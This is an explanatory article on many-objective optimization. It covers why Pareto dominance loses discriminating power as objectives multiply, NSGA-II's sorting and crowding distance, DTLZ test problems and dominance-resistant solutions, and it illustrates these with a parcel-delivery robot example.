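# Many-objective optimization and the failure of Pareto dominance as objectives multiply

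## Objectives, Pareto dominance and how a search uses them

Many-objective optimization is the search for good solutions to problems with four or more objectives, which are measured quantities to maximize or minimize. It is a branch of multi-objective optimization, whose methods were mostly developed on problems with two or three objectives. Many of those methods compare solutions by Pareto dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. This rule doesn't require deciding which objectives matter more. It eliminates most of a random sample when there are two objectives but almost none of it when there are more than ten, so a search that relies on dominance then has little basis for preferring one solution to another.

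Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, proposed the term "evolutionary many-objective optimisation" for multi-objective problems of increased scale, and credited the phrase "many-objectives" to a 2002 paper by Farina and Amato. The threshold of four objectives is a convention and doesn't mark an abrupt change from three. Ishibuchi, Tsukamoto and Nojima (2008) reported it as common usage in *Evolutionary many-objective optimization*.

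### A robot with several scores

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along city pavements. Its policy is the rule that maps sensor readings to actions, such as changing speed, braking or waiting at a kerb. Each delivery earns the policy a total score on each objective. Because deliveries vary, the policy is judged by its average score over many of them, called the expected return. With m objectives, a policy π has a vector of expected returns, J(π) = (J₁(π), …, J_m(π)). Here one component is speed and the others are separate safety measures, such as the room the robot leaves to pedestrians and the care it takes at road crossings. An operator could add braking distance, battery reserve and damage to parcels. Every objective is scored so that higher is better.

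When all objectives are maximized, π dominates π′ if J_i(π) ≥ J_i(π′) for every i and J_j(π) > J_j(π′) for at least one j. For minimized objectives, the inequalities are reversed. Here are four policies with invented scores out of ten, compared first on speed and pedestrian clearance, then on all three objectives.

| Policy | Speed | Pedestrian clearance | Crossing safety | On the first two objectives | On all three |
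|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | Non-dominated | Non-dominated |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | Non-dominated | Non-dominated |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | B dominates it | Non-dominated |
| D | 4 | 2 | 9 | A, B and C dominate it | Non-dominated |

With two objectives, speed and room left for pedestrians, B dominates C because it is better on both, and every other policy dominates D. When crossing safety is added as a third objective, neither C nor D is dominated. There is a fair case for keeping C, since scoring 8 rather than B's 5 at crossings might well be worth losing one point on each of the other objectives. The case for D is much weaker. It is the slowest policy and passes closest to pedestrians, but it remains non-dominated because it scores one point higher than C on crossing safety.

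Adding an objective can make a dominated solution non-dominated, but it can't do the reverse unless two solutions tie exactly on all the existing objectives. Suppose policy Y is non-dominated on m objectives and we add another. For policy Z to dominate Y now, Z must be at least as good as Y on all the original objectives. Since Z didn't dominate Y on those objectives, the two must have tied on every one of them.

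A policy is non-dominated relative to the set being compared, here the four policies in the table. It is Pareto optimal only if no feasible policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of objective vectors of all the Pareto-optimal policies. If a feasible fifth policy scored 7, 7 and 9, it would dominate B, C and D, so none of the three would be Pareto optimal even though they are non-dominated in the table. A search can compare only the solutions in its current sample, so it can establish that a solution is non-dominated in that sample but usually not that it is Pareto optimal.

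The size of the Pareto front depends on how the objectives interact. Purshouse and Fleming distinguish conflict, where a change that improves one objective worsens another, from harmony, where a change improves both. They add that the same two objectives can show both relationships within one problem. For example, slowing down near kerbs probably improves both the robot's pedestrian clearance and its crossing safety, until the robot is so slow that it blocks the pavement.

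The familiar alternative to Pareto dominance is the weighted sum, which Srinivas and Deb (1994) describe as averaging the objectives with a weight vector. It fixes weights w₁, …, w_m and picks the policy with the largest w₁J₁ + … + w_mJ_m. This always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. In the table above, C ranks first with equal weights, while A ranks first if speed gets half the weight and the other objectives share the rest evenly. Each choice of weights yields one answer, so someone who wants to see the range of trade-offs has to run the optimization repeatedly. Avoiding those repeated runs was much of the appeal of evolutionary methods, which work on a whole set of solutions at once.

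### NSGA-II, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions. Over many rounds, it makes altered copies of them and keeps the better solutions. The standard example for several objectives is NSGA-II. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced it as the second version of Srinivas and Deb's "nondominated sorting genetic algorithm". When NSGA-II is applied to the robot, each policy is written as a list of numerical settings, and one round goes as follows.

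1. **Start from a population.** There are N policies, say 100. In the first round they are random.
2. **Choose parents.** The algorithm draws two policies at random and keeps the better one, and repeats this until it has enough parents. "Better" means a better dominance rank; if the ranks are equal, it means lying in a less crowded region of objective space.
3. **Vary them.** Recombination mixes the settings of two parents, and mutation nudges individual settings. The result is N children.
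4. **Merge and sort.** Parents and children go into one pool of 2N. The policies that nothing in the pool dominates form the first front. Set those aside, and the policies that nothing in the remainder dominates form the second front, and so on until every policy has a rank.
5. **Decide who survives.** The algorithm admits whole fronts in order of rank until the next one no longer fits into the N places. From that last front it takes the least crowded policies.

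Parents compete with their children in step 4, so a good policy cannot be lost just because the next generation is worse. This is called elitism, and the lack of it was a standard criticism of the first NSGA.

For each policy, the sorting algorithm counts the policies that dominate it and lists the policies it dominates. Policies with a count of zero make up the first front. Removing them lowers the counts of the policies on their lists, and those whose counts fall to zero make up the second front. For n solutions and m objectives, this takes on the order of m·n² comparisons, so going from two objectives to twelve requires about six times as many. That increase is tolerable, but adding objectives can also make the ranking useless. On speed and clearance alone, the four policies fall into three fronts: A and B, then C, then D. On three objectives, all four fall into one front and receive the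 same rank.

NSGA-II chooses between solutions in the same front by crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds each one in that front. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the members of the front from lowest to highest. The two at the ends get an infinite distance, which protects the extremes of the front. Every other member gets the gap between its two neighbours, divided by the range of that objective. A solution's crowding distance is the sum of these values over all objectives.

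With all four policies in a single front, A, B and D each sit at the end of at least one line, so their totals are infinite. Only C has a finite one:

- Speed: its neighbours score 4 and 6, over a range of 5, which gives 0.4.
- Pedestrian clearance: its neighbours score 3 and 7, over a range of 5, which gives 0.8.
- Crossing safety: its neighbours score 5 and 9, over a range of 5, which gives 0.8.

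If only three places are left, the search drops C and keeps D, even though C has the highest total score, 2.0.

The infinite distances are only part of the reason C ranks last. On a two-objective front, the objectives rank the solutions in opposite orders (the fastest policy leaves the least room), so the same two solutions are at the ends of both rankings and only those two are protected. With m objectives, up to 2m solutions can be protected. In their experiments, Purshouse and Fleming replaced infinity with the largest distance that any non-boundary solution had on that objective. Under that rule, A, B and D each score 2.4, and C is still last.

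The four policies are invented, so they are not evidence about real runs. Ishibuchi and colleagues make the same point with a five-objective case. One solution does well on all five objectives, and another does better on one but much worse on the other four. Neither dominates the other, but NSGA-II ranks the second higher because its extreme value gives it an infinite crowding distance.

In this algorithm, dominance pushes solutions towards the front (convergence) through the ranks in steps 2, 4 and 5. Crowding distance supplies diversity, an even and wide spread of solutions. It was meant as a tie-breaker, so how often it is used depends on how many ties there are. With N = 100 and fronts of 40, 35 and 50 in the merged pool, dominance settles the first 75 places and crowding distance fills the last 25 from the third front. If the first front alone holds 130 policies, crowding distance picks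 all 100 survivors from it. Ishibuchi and colleagues point out that the new parents are then all non-dominated with respect to one another, so in the next round the ranks exert no selection pressure (no preference for better solutions over worse ones) when the algorithm chooses which of them will breed.

Purshouse and Fleming ran two versions of NSGA-II to separate the effect of dominance from that of rewarding spread. One was the standard algorithm, apart from the softened boundary rule. The other kept the dominance comparisons but broke every tie at random instead of by crowding, so any difference in behaviour between the two comes from the reward for spread. They argued that their findings should carry over to other algorithms that select first by dominance and then by density, as most Pareto-based methods did at the time.

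### The DTLZ test problems

Testing any of this requires problems whose correct answer stays known as the number of objectives changes. The most common choice is the DTLZ family, a set of artificial functions published in 2002 by Deb, Thiele, Laumanns and Zitzler and named after their initials. The functions take two kinds of input. Position variables set where a solution lies along the front, and so which trade-off it makes. Distance variables set how far the solution is from the front, and so how well it makes that trade-off. For the robot, position variables would set how much speed to give up for safety, and distance variables would set how well the robot drives at that balance.

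DTLZ2, the member that Purshouse and Fleming used, shows the construction. All its objectives are minimized. With three of them, two position variables x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 act as angles:

f₁ = (1 + g) · cos(x₁π/2) · cos(x₂π/2)

f₂ = (1 + g) · cos(x₁π/2) · sin(x₂π/2)

f₃ = (1 + g) · sin(x₁π/2)

Here g is the sum of (x_i − 0.5)² over the distance variables, and Purshouse and Fleming used ten of these. The squares of the three objectives add up to (1 + g)², so every solution lies at distance 1 + g from the origin. The front is the part of the unit sphere where no objective is negative, so each solution's distance from the front is g.

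When both position variables and all ten distance variables are 0.5, the result is the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) on the front. Changing the distance variables to 0.7 raises g to 0.4 and moves the point directly outwards to (0.7, 0.7, 0.99). The new point has the same trade-off but is worse in every objective, so the original dominates it. Random distance variables give an average g of about 0.83, and the worst possible value is 2.5. Each further objective adds one position variable and one more factor to the products, but the ten distance variables stay the same. Getting close to the front is therefore no harder with twelve objectives than with three, as far as g is concerned. If an algorithm does well with three objectives but badly with twelve, the cause is how it compares and selects solutions, or how its offspring perform in those comparisons.

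In a real robot, by contrast, a single setting such as braking force will usually affect both the trade-off and the competence. So many researchers have also tuned their algorithms on these functions that success on them may not be a good guide to performance on other problems. Ishibuchi, Setoguchi and colleagues warn in *Performance of Decomposition-Based Many-Objective Algorithms Strongly Depends on Pareto Front Shapes* of overspecialization to DTLZ and to WFG, another widely used family of test problems.

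### Four effects under one name

"The many-objective problem" may mean any of four things, all of which appear in Purshouse and Fleming's paper. Incomparability is the growing share of a sample that nothing else in the sample dominates. Dominance resistance is the growing difficulty of producing a new solution that dominates an existing one. Purshouse and Fleming credit the term to a 2001 paper by Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi. Diversity pressure is the influence that a measure such as crowding distance gains once dominance no longer separates solutions, and it can favour solutions far from the front. The fourth is the size of the front. If all m objectives conflict, the front is a surface of m − 1 dimensions, and the number of points needed to cover it at a fixed resolution grows exponentially with m.

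The four problems often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others. Removing crowding distance from NSGA-II would end the diversity pressure but leave C and D still incomparable. Even an algorithm that returned only Pareto-optimal policies would give the robot's operator far more of them than anyone could read through.

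## How the share of non-dominated solutions grows

Each added objective gives a poor solution another way to beat a good one, so fewer solutions in a sample can be ruled out as dominated. The chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other halves with each added objective, and so does the share of small changes to a solution that improve every objective. Meanwhile, the expected number of non-dominated solutions in a sample of n rises towards n.

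### Random pairs and small changes

If two solutions are drawn at random and ties never occur, the first is better on any single objective with probability 1/2. If the objectives are also independent, so that a solution's score on one carries no information about its score on another, the first is better on all m objectives with probability 1/2^m. The second is equally likely to be better on all m, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × 1/2^m = 1/2^(m−1). *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) states this formula with both assumptions. Under these assumptions, dominance settles half of all comparisons on two objectives, one in 16 on five and one in 512 on ten, whether the objectives are maximized or minimized.

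A search, though, mostly alters a solution slightly and checks whether the result is better, and rarely compares unrelated solutions. If the change is small enough, each objective responds almost linearly, so half of the possible directions of change improve it and the opposite half make it worse. If m objectives respond to the settings in unrelated ways, about 1/2^m of the directions improve all of them, which is a quarter for two objectives and just under 0.1% for ten. Someone adjusting the delivery robot's policy at random would need about a thousand small adjustments to find one that raised all ten scores.

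The two formulas differ only by a factor of two, but they describe different situations. The number of random solutions that dominate a given solution depends on how good that solution is. If a policy beats 90% of random policies on each of ten independent objectives, the chance that a random policy dominates it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The 0.1% share of improving changes doesn't depend on quality in that way, as long as the objectives respond independently to a change. Near the Pareto front, they stop responding independently, and the share shrinks to zero at a Pareto-optimal solution.

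### The expected number in a sample

Let A(n, m) be the expected number of non-dominated solutions among n random solutions with m independent objectives, again assuming no ties. With one objective, only the best solution is non-dominated, so A(n, 1) = 1.

For more objectives, sort the n solutions from best to worst on the last objective and look at the one in place k. The solutions below it are worse on that objective, so they can't dominate it. The k − 1 solutions above it are better there, so any one of them dominates it if it is also better on the other m − 1 objectives. The solution in place k is therefore non-dominated exactly when it is non-dominated among the first k on those m − 1 objectives. Since the objectives are independent, its place in the order has no bearing on its other scores, and its chance is the same as that of any other solution in the first k, namely A(k, m−1)/k.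 Adding up these chances gives the recursion

A(n, m) = Σ A(k, m−1)/k, summed over k from 1 to n.

For m = 2, the expected number of non-dominated solutions is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.08 for four solutions. For m = 3 and four solutions, it is 1 + 1.5/2 + 1.83/3 + 2.08/4 = 2.88. The four invented robot policies had two non-dominated members on two objectives, close to the expected number, and four on three objectives, which is more than expected. Here are the values for n = 100, next to the other two quantities and an approximation for large n.

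| m | Chance that one of two dominates the other | Share of small changes that improve everything | Expected non-dominated among 100 | (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 27.9 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 43.9 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 72.5 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 93.8 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 98.1 | 0.5 |

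On ten objectives, dominance eliminates about six of the hundred.

The number of non-dominated solutions can't be calculated by treating pairwise comparisons as independent, because all of a solution's comparisons involve that same solution. A solution that scores well on most objectives will probably not be dominated by any other, while one that scores badly will probably be dominated by several. Among 100 solutions with five objectives, one solution dominates the other in about 309 of the 4,950 pairs. Those pairs eliminate only 56 solutions, leaving 44, because many of the same solutions are dominated repeatedly. With m objectives, a given solution avoids being dominated by one other with probability 1 − 1/2^m, so assuming independence gives a probability of (1 − 1/2^m)^99 that none of the other 99 dominates it. For five objectives, this predicts 4.3 non-dominated solutions, about a tenth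 of the correct number.

An exact formula takes account of this. Bai, Devroye and colleagues (2005), in *Maxima in Hypercubes*, trace it to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*:

A(n, m) = n/(m−1)! · ∫ (1 − x)^(n−1) · (−ln x)^(m−1) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

Here x is the probability that one random solution dominates a given solution. It varies from solution to solution, with probability density (−ln x)^(m−1)/(m−1)!. The factor (1 − x)^(n−1) is the probability that none of the other n − 1 solutions dominates the given one.

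For fixed m and large n, the integral is close to (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!. Bai and colleagues credit this approximation to Kuksa and Šor for two and three objectives, and to Berezovskii and Travkin for any number. They also list half a dozen later rederivations of such results, including one by Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson in 1978. Optimization researchers know the result partly through that 1978 paper. In *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2007), Corne and Knowles cite both it and Bai and colleagues for the claim that the non-dominated share of random vectors rises quickly with the number of objectives.

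The approximation applies for fixed m and large n, and the last column of the table shows how it fails when n is too small. With 100 solutions, it peaks at five objectives and then falls, although adding objectives does not shrink the non-dominated set. The approximation is more useful for showing what happens as the sample grows. A power of ln n grows much more slowly than n, so for any fixed m the non-dominated share eventually falls towards zero. With five objectives, the recursion gives a share of 44% for 100 solutions but only 4.3% for 10,000. A larger population therefore helps dominance distinguish between solutions, but the gain is small when there are many objectives. With ten, going from 100 solutions to 1,000 lowers the share only from 94% to 77%.

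All these figures are averages. For two objectives and n = 100, the variance formula of Bai and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a single sample could easily contain three non-dominated solutions or seven.

### Counts on NK-landscapes

Allmendinger and colleagues measured the share of non-dominated solutions on NK-landscapes, a family of artificial problems in which every solution is a string of bits. Each objective is the average of one random contribution per bit, and the goal is to maximize it. Each contribution depends on its own bit and k others. They used strings of ten bits with k = 0, so each contribution depended only on its own bit, and generated 30 landscapes for each number of objectives from 2 to 20. Ten bits allow 1,024 solutions, few enough to check every one.

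Under 5% of all solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about 50% with seven and over 99% with twenty. For 1,024 independent solutions, the recursion gives 0.7% with two objectives and 40% with seven, so the measured shares rise in a similar way but are probably somewhat higher. Exact agreement would be surprising, since strings that share most of their bits also share most of their score. With only ten bits, randomly generated objectives are also always at least slightly correlated. Allmendinger and colleagues found that such accidental correlations explained the small gaps between the pairwise formula and their data.

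With twenty objectives, a randomly chosen string has a more than 99% chance of being Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is little reason to prefer one string over another. These percentages depend on how small the landscape is. With seven objectives, the recursion gives a non-dominated share of only about 16% for 10,000 independent solutions.

They also drew random samples from the landscapes, since a search in its first round has a similar set of solutions. In samples of ten, about 30% of solutions were non-dominated with two objectives, 50% with three, more than 70% with four and more than 90% with six. The recursion gives 29%, 51%, 69% and 89%. With twelve or more objectives, the share stayed above 90% at every sample size they tried. The recursion is close here too, giving 90% for 1,000 solutions with twelve objectives.

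The problem gets worse in later generations because NSGA-II discards dominated solutions whenever it can. Its population soon contains a larger share of non-dominated solutions than a random sample would. In *Difficulty in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization of Discrete Objective Functions with Different Granularities*, Ishibuchi, Yamane and Nojima describe almost the whole population becoming non-dominated within a few generations on problems with four or more objectives.

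### Correlated objectives

All the formulas above assume independent objectives, and correlation changes them a great deal. If the scores on two objectives follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, one of two solutions dominates the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 86% for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = −0.9.

The effect of correlation grows with the number of objectives. Suppose every pair of objectives has a correlation of 1/2. The gap between two solutions on objective i then behaves like Z_i − Z₀, where Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_m are independent draws from one normal distribution. All m gaps are positive exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the m + 1 draws, which has probability 1/(m+1). They are all negative with the same probability, so one solution dominates the other with probability 2/(m+1). This falls much more slowly as m grows than the exponential decay under independence.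 With ten objectives, the probability is 18%, compared with 0.2% under independence.

Conflict between objectives has the opposite effect, but there is a limit to how strongly they can all conflict. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, note that if every pair of m objectives has the same correlation ρ, then ρ can't be lower than −1/(m−1). Two objectives can be exact opposites, but the lowest correlation three can share is −0.5. If each objective is rescaled to variance 1, their sum has variance m + m(m−1)ρ, which would be negative for any ρ below the limit.

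At the limit, the variance of the sum of the objectives is zero, so every solution has the same total. A solution that dominated another would have a higher total, so no solution dominates any other. With eleven objectives, this happens at a correlation of only −0.1, so checking the objectives in pairs would show almost no conflict even though dominance cannot rank any of the solutions.

Bai and colleagues analyzed a less extreme case, in which points are spread evenly over a simplex. No coordinate is negative and the coordinates add up to at most 1, as if all the objectives drew on one budget. The expected number of non-dominated points then grows like n^((m−1)/m), much faster than a power of ln n. With three objectives, about 1,200 of 10,000 points are non-dominated, compared with 49 when the objectives are independent.

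Verel and colleagues tested the effect of correlation between objectives by building NK-landscapes in which they could set it. They used strings of 18 bits and two, three or five objectives, and examined all 262,144 solutions in each of 30 landscapes per setting. Changing the correlation changed the Pareto-optimal share by several orders of magnitude. Increasing the number of interacting bits, which makes a landscape more rugged, had no major influence on the share.

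Correlation between objectives has a similar effect when each solution is compared only with its neighbours. In *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) counted the solutions that no neighbour dominates, where a search that moves only to dominating neighbours gets stuck. With two objectives and each bit's contribution depending on four others, there were 82,093 such solutions at a correlation of −0.9 (31% of the landscape) and 672 at +0.9 (0.3%). At −0.2, the number rose about tenfold from two objectives to three, and about tenfold again from three to five. The increase was smaller when the correlation was positive. They also ran a simple climber of this kind a thousand times on each landscape, and it took fewer steps before stopping on landscapes with more of these solutions.

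For the delivery robot, adding a second measure of pedestrian clearance that closely tracks the first would make few more pairs of solutions incomparable, but adding an objective that conflicts with all the others, as speed may well do, would make many more incomparable.

### Ties and noisy estimates

Ties aside, adding an objective never makes a non-dominated solution dominated, so it can't reduce the number of non-dominated solutions in a fixed sample. Corne and Knowles report a more general form of this rule from di Pierro's work, that a solution non-dominated on every subset of z objectives is also non-dominated on every subset of z + 1.

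Ties are common when scores are coarse. Ishibuchi and colleagues studied a 500-item knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable items within weight limits, and rounded its objectives up to multiples of 100. Two solutions that had each been slightly ahead on a different objective could now tie on one of them, leaving one solution dominated. Rounding lowered NSGA-II's hypervolume, the volume of objective space that its final solutions dominate, by 5.6% on two objectives but raised it by 3.0% on eight. MOEA/D, which optimizes weighted combinations of the objectives rather than selecting by dominance, did worse with rounding at every number of objectives. This contrast fits their explanation that rounding helped NSGA-II on eight objectives by leaving fewer non-dominated solutions.

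Noise has the opposite effect from rounding because it breaks ties at random. An operator can only estimate the robot's expected returns by averaging over a limited number of deliveries, and luck affects each average. Suppose two policies differ so slightly that luck decides which one looks better on each objective. If luck on one objective is independent of luck on another, the comparison is equivalent to m coin tosses, and the pairwise formula applies. The policies then look incomparable with probability 1 − 1/2^(m−1), which is 50% on two objectives and 99.8% on ten. This incomparability comes entirely from errors in the estimates, not from a real trade-off.

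Estimation error can also hide a real improvement, especially when there are many objectives. Suppose a new policy is better than the old one by 0.1 on every objective, and the standard error of each estimated difference is also 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the new policy looks better on any one objective with probability 0.84, on both of two objectives with probability 0.71, and on all of ten with probability 0.18. With ten objectives, a search that accepts a new policy only if it appears to dominate the old one would miss this improvement more than four times in five.

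More data can fix this, unlike real conflict between objectives. To recognize that improvement 95% of the time, the operator needs only about 1.7 times as many deliveries with ten objectives as with two. Testing both policies on the same routes also helps, because a hard route then lowers both sets of scores and its effect partly cancels out of the difference. But extra data helps least late in a search, when the surviving policies resemble one another, because halving the difference between two policies quadruples the number of deliveries needed to detect it.

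## Poor solutions that almost nothing dominates

Some solutions stay non-dominated for many generations even though they are far from the Pareto front. Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001) named them dominance-resistant solutions in *Failure of Pareto-Based MOEAs* (multi-objective evolutionary algorithms), and credited Kita and colleagues with noticing them in a 1996 paper. By their definition, such a solution is extremely inferior to others on at least one objective, yet a search hardly ever finds a solution that dominates it.

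Ikeda and colleagues complained that researchers tended to assume a solution that almost nothing dominates must be close to the front. NSGA-II depends on that assumption, so it gives a dominance-resistant solution the same rank as the best solutions in the population and can select it as a parent.

### Extremes and the wider phenomenon

A Pareto-optimal extreme can look just as bad, but no feasible solution dominates it. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives the example of a search that minimizes the error rate and size of a predictive model. A tiny model with a large error tends to stay non-dominated for many generations, although no user would accept it. If every other model of that size or smaller has a larger error, the tiny model is Pareto optimal, and a search for the whole front should keep it.

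A search can't easily tell dominance-resistant solutions from boundary solutions by their scores. In *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with two minimized objectives whose front satisfies f₁^(1/4) + f₂^(1/4) = 1. The middle of this front is (0.0625, 0.0625) and its ends are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The ends are Pareto optimal, even though moving from the middle to either one improves one objective by only about 0.06 and worsens the other by about 0.94. Wang and colleagues tested five algorithms that had removed most resistant solutions from three-objective variants of DTLZ, where NSGA-II had failed to do so. On the new problem, four of the five found only the middle of the front, while NSGA-II reached the ends.

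Purshouse and Fleming use "dominance resistance" to mean something broader than the existence of such solutions. They measured it as the share of children that neither parent dominates, excluding exact copies. On DTLZ2, this share was high over a much wider range of mutation and recombination settings with twelve objectives than with three. Good and poor children count equally towards the share, so a high value doesn't show that the population contains dominance-resistant solutions.

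Later papers often conflate the two. Liu, Zhu and Li (2021), in *Solving many-objective optimization problems by a Pareto-based evolutionary algorithm*, attribute dominance-resistant solutions to a phenomenon that comes with many objectives. More objectives may well produce more of these solutions, but they can ruin a search with only three objectives.

### A worked example with three objectives

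The 2001 example has two variables, x and y, each between −50 and 50, and three objectives to minimize:

f₁ = x²

f₂ = (x − 20)²

f₃ = y²

The first objective is lowest at x = 0 and the second at x = 20, so any x between 0 and 20 is a trade-off between them. The variable y affects only the third objective, which is lowest at y = 0. The Pareto-optimal solutions are therefore the points with y = 0 and x from 0 to 20.

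| Solution (x, y) | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Solutions that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 40) | 64 | 144 | 1,600 | A line segment: x = 8, y between −40 and 40 |
| (12, 6) | 144 | 64 | 36 | A line segment: x = 12, y between −6 and 6 |
| (−3, 10) | 9 | 529 | 100 | A rectangle: x from −3 to 3, y from −10 to 10 |

The point (12, 6) is plainly better than (8, 40), but it doesn't dominate it. It is much better on the third objective and better on the second, but worse on the first. Reducing its y to zero wouldn't make it dominate, because y has no effect on the first objective.

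To dominate (8, 40), a solution needs f₁ of at most 64, which requires x between −8 and 8, and f₂ of at most 144, which requires x between 8 and 32. Only x = 8 meets both conditions. The dominating solutions therefore lie on a line segment, which has no area, and a random point in the square has zero probability of landing on it. By contrast, the solutions that dominate (−3, 10) fill a rectangle covering 1.2% of the square, so random sampling would hit one about once in 83 tries.

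The same argument applies to every solution with x strictly between 0 and 20, whatever its y. These solutions fill a strip 20 wide and 100 high, which is 20% of the square. Ikeda and colleagues count the whole strip as dominance-resistant. By their own definition this includes slightly too many solutions, since those with y close to zero are nearly optimal, but four-fifths of the strip has y more than 10 away from zero.

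This failure differs from the incomparability that comes with many objectives. In a random sample of 10,000 solutions, about 2,000 would fall in the strip, and all of them would be non-dominated. With three independent objectives, only 49 solutions would be non-dominated. The non-dominated share can't fall below about 20% however large the sample, so using a larger population doesn't make dominance any better at removing the bad solutions in the strip.

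### How two algorithms behaved

Ikeda and colleagues compared a simple dominance-based algorithm with a predator-prey method by Laumanns, Rudolph and Schwefel. The dominance-based algorithm keeps 100 solutions and creates one child at a time. It discards the child if any member of the population dominates it. Otherwise, the child replaces a dominated member or, if there is none, the most crowded one. In the predator-prey method, each predator has one objective and removes the solution within its reach that is worst on that objective, with no dominance comparisons.

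On an ordinary two-objective problem, the dominance-based algorithm did better with 100 solutions than the predator-prey method did with 900. Very few of its solutions were off the front, and they covered more of it. With the same settings, the predator-prey method did better on the three-objective example. Its population gathered near y = 0 with x between 0 and 20, though unevenly and with some gaps. The dominance-based population spread over the entire strip, with y anywhere from −50 to 50.

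The evidence for this contrast is plots of the populations, without statistics over repeated runs, but the geometry makes it easy to believe. Dominance can remove solutions outside the strip, but inside it, reducing y almost never produces a dominating solution. A predator assigned to f₃ removes solutions with a large y regardless of their x.

The failure also depends on how the search creates children. The dominance-based algorithm used Gaussian mutation, which adds normally distributed random amounts to the variables and so almost never leaves x unchanged. An algorithm that sometimes changes only one variable could go from (8, 40) to (8, 10) in one step, and the child would dominate its parent. Ikeda and colleagues acknowledge this for binary-coded algorithms, which can flip bits in y without changing x. They add that rotating the problem, so that each stored variable affects both x and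 y, would make those algorithms fail too. Their remedy was α-domination, which allows a large gain on one objective to outweigh a small loss on another.

### Separate variables for separate objectives

The example is what Ikeda and colleagues call a block-separable problem. One group of variables, x, determines K of the objectives, and a separate group, y, determines the other L. A solution is Pareto optimal for the whole problem exactly when x is Pareto optimal on its K objectives and y is Pareto optimal on its L.

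They prove that if x\* is Pareto optimal on its own objectives but y° is not, then a solution (x, y) dominates (x\*, y°) if and only if x has the same value as x\* on all K objectives and y dominates y° on the other L.

Any solution (x, y) that dominates (x\*, y°) must be at least as good on the K objectives. Since x\* is Pareto optimal on them, no x can be at least as good on all K and better on one. So x must tie with x\* on all K, and the improvement must come entirely from y. Conversely, a solution that ties on the K objectives and dominates on the other L dominates overall.

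Usually the set of x that tie exactly with x\* has measure zero, so a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting it. In the worked example, the set is the single value x = 8. With more variables it might be a curve or a surface, but it has fewer dimensions than the space around it as long as the objectives are nowhere flat. Even if half of all possible y would improve on y°, the search would still have to pair one of them with an x from this set.

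Coarse scores are an exception, because they make ties common. If we round the objectives in the example up to multiples of 100, as Ishibuchi and colleagues did with their knapsack problem, the solutions that dominate (8, 40) have x between about 5.9 and 10 and y between about −38.7 and 38.7. They fill 3.2% of the square, compared with none of it without rounding.

Ikeda and colleagues conclude that a large portion of the solutions to block-separable problems are dominance-resistant, but this depends on the number of variables. If two objectives share two variables instead of one, the Pareto-optimal x typically form a curve in a plane, so the exactly resistant solutions have measure zero. This probably protects a search less than it seems to, because a search doesn't sample evenly. If selection brings x close to its optimal set before y is good, the search ends up where improving y alone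 is hardest.

With a single objective in each group, the best x is typically one value, so the strip shrinks to a line. One group needs at least two conflicting objectives for the strip to have any width. The other group needs at least one, so a block-separable problem must have at least three objectives to have a resistant region as large as this one.

Suppose the delivery robot holds its parcels with a clamp. The clamp settings affect only damage to parcels, and the driving settings affect only speed and pedestrian clearance. One policy drives as well as any policy can at its balance of speed and clearance, but it grips so hard that it crushes half the parcels. Only a policy with exactly the same speed and clearance can dominate it. An engineer would loosen the clamp and leave the driving alone. A search that adjusts all the settings together will also change the driving a little, so any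 gentler policy it finds will almost always be slightly worse on speed or clearance. If the policy is a neural network, most of its weights may affect both driving and grip, and there may be no separate clamp setting to adjust.

Noise makes even the engineer's fix hard to recognize, because it randomly breaks the ties on speed and clearance. If the errors are independent, the improved policy appears at least as good as the original on both objectives only a quarter of the time.

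### Solutions close to the resistant region

A policy can be hard to dominate without being exactly optimal on one group of objectives. In *Weak Pareto Boundary*, Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025) measure a solution's degree of dominance resistance as one divided by the probability that a random draw dominates it. This degree is infinite on the weak Pareto boundary, which consists of dominated solutions, such as the point (8, 40), that no other solution beats on every objective at once.

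The chance of dominating a solution near the boundary depends on the solution's distance from the boundary, Δ, and on ν, the number of objectives on which nearby boundary solutions can't improve without getting worse on another. For (8, 40), ν is 2, because only y² can improve freely. Zheng and colleagues show that the volume of objective space that dominates the solution shrinks in proportion to Δ^ν as Δ approaches zero. In one of their three-objective cases, the front runs from 0 to 1 on every objective and the solution scores 1.3 on each objective where it is poor. In their fitted curves, reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the dominating volume about 13 times smaller for ν = 1 and about 113 times smaller for ν = 2.

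These calculations assume that new solutions fall evenly over the feasible part of objective space, which an evolutionary search doesn't guarantee. But they show how extra objectives can make the problem worse. If the operator adds conflicting measures of driving, ν rises, and policies that drive almost optimally but crush parcels become harder to dominate.

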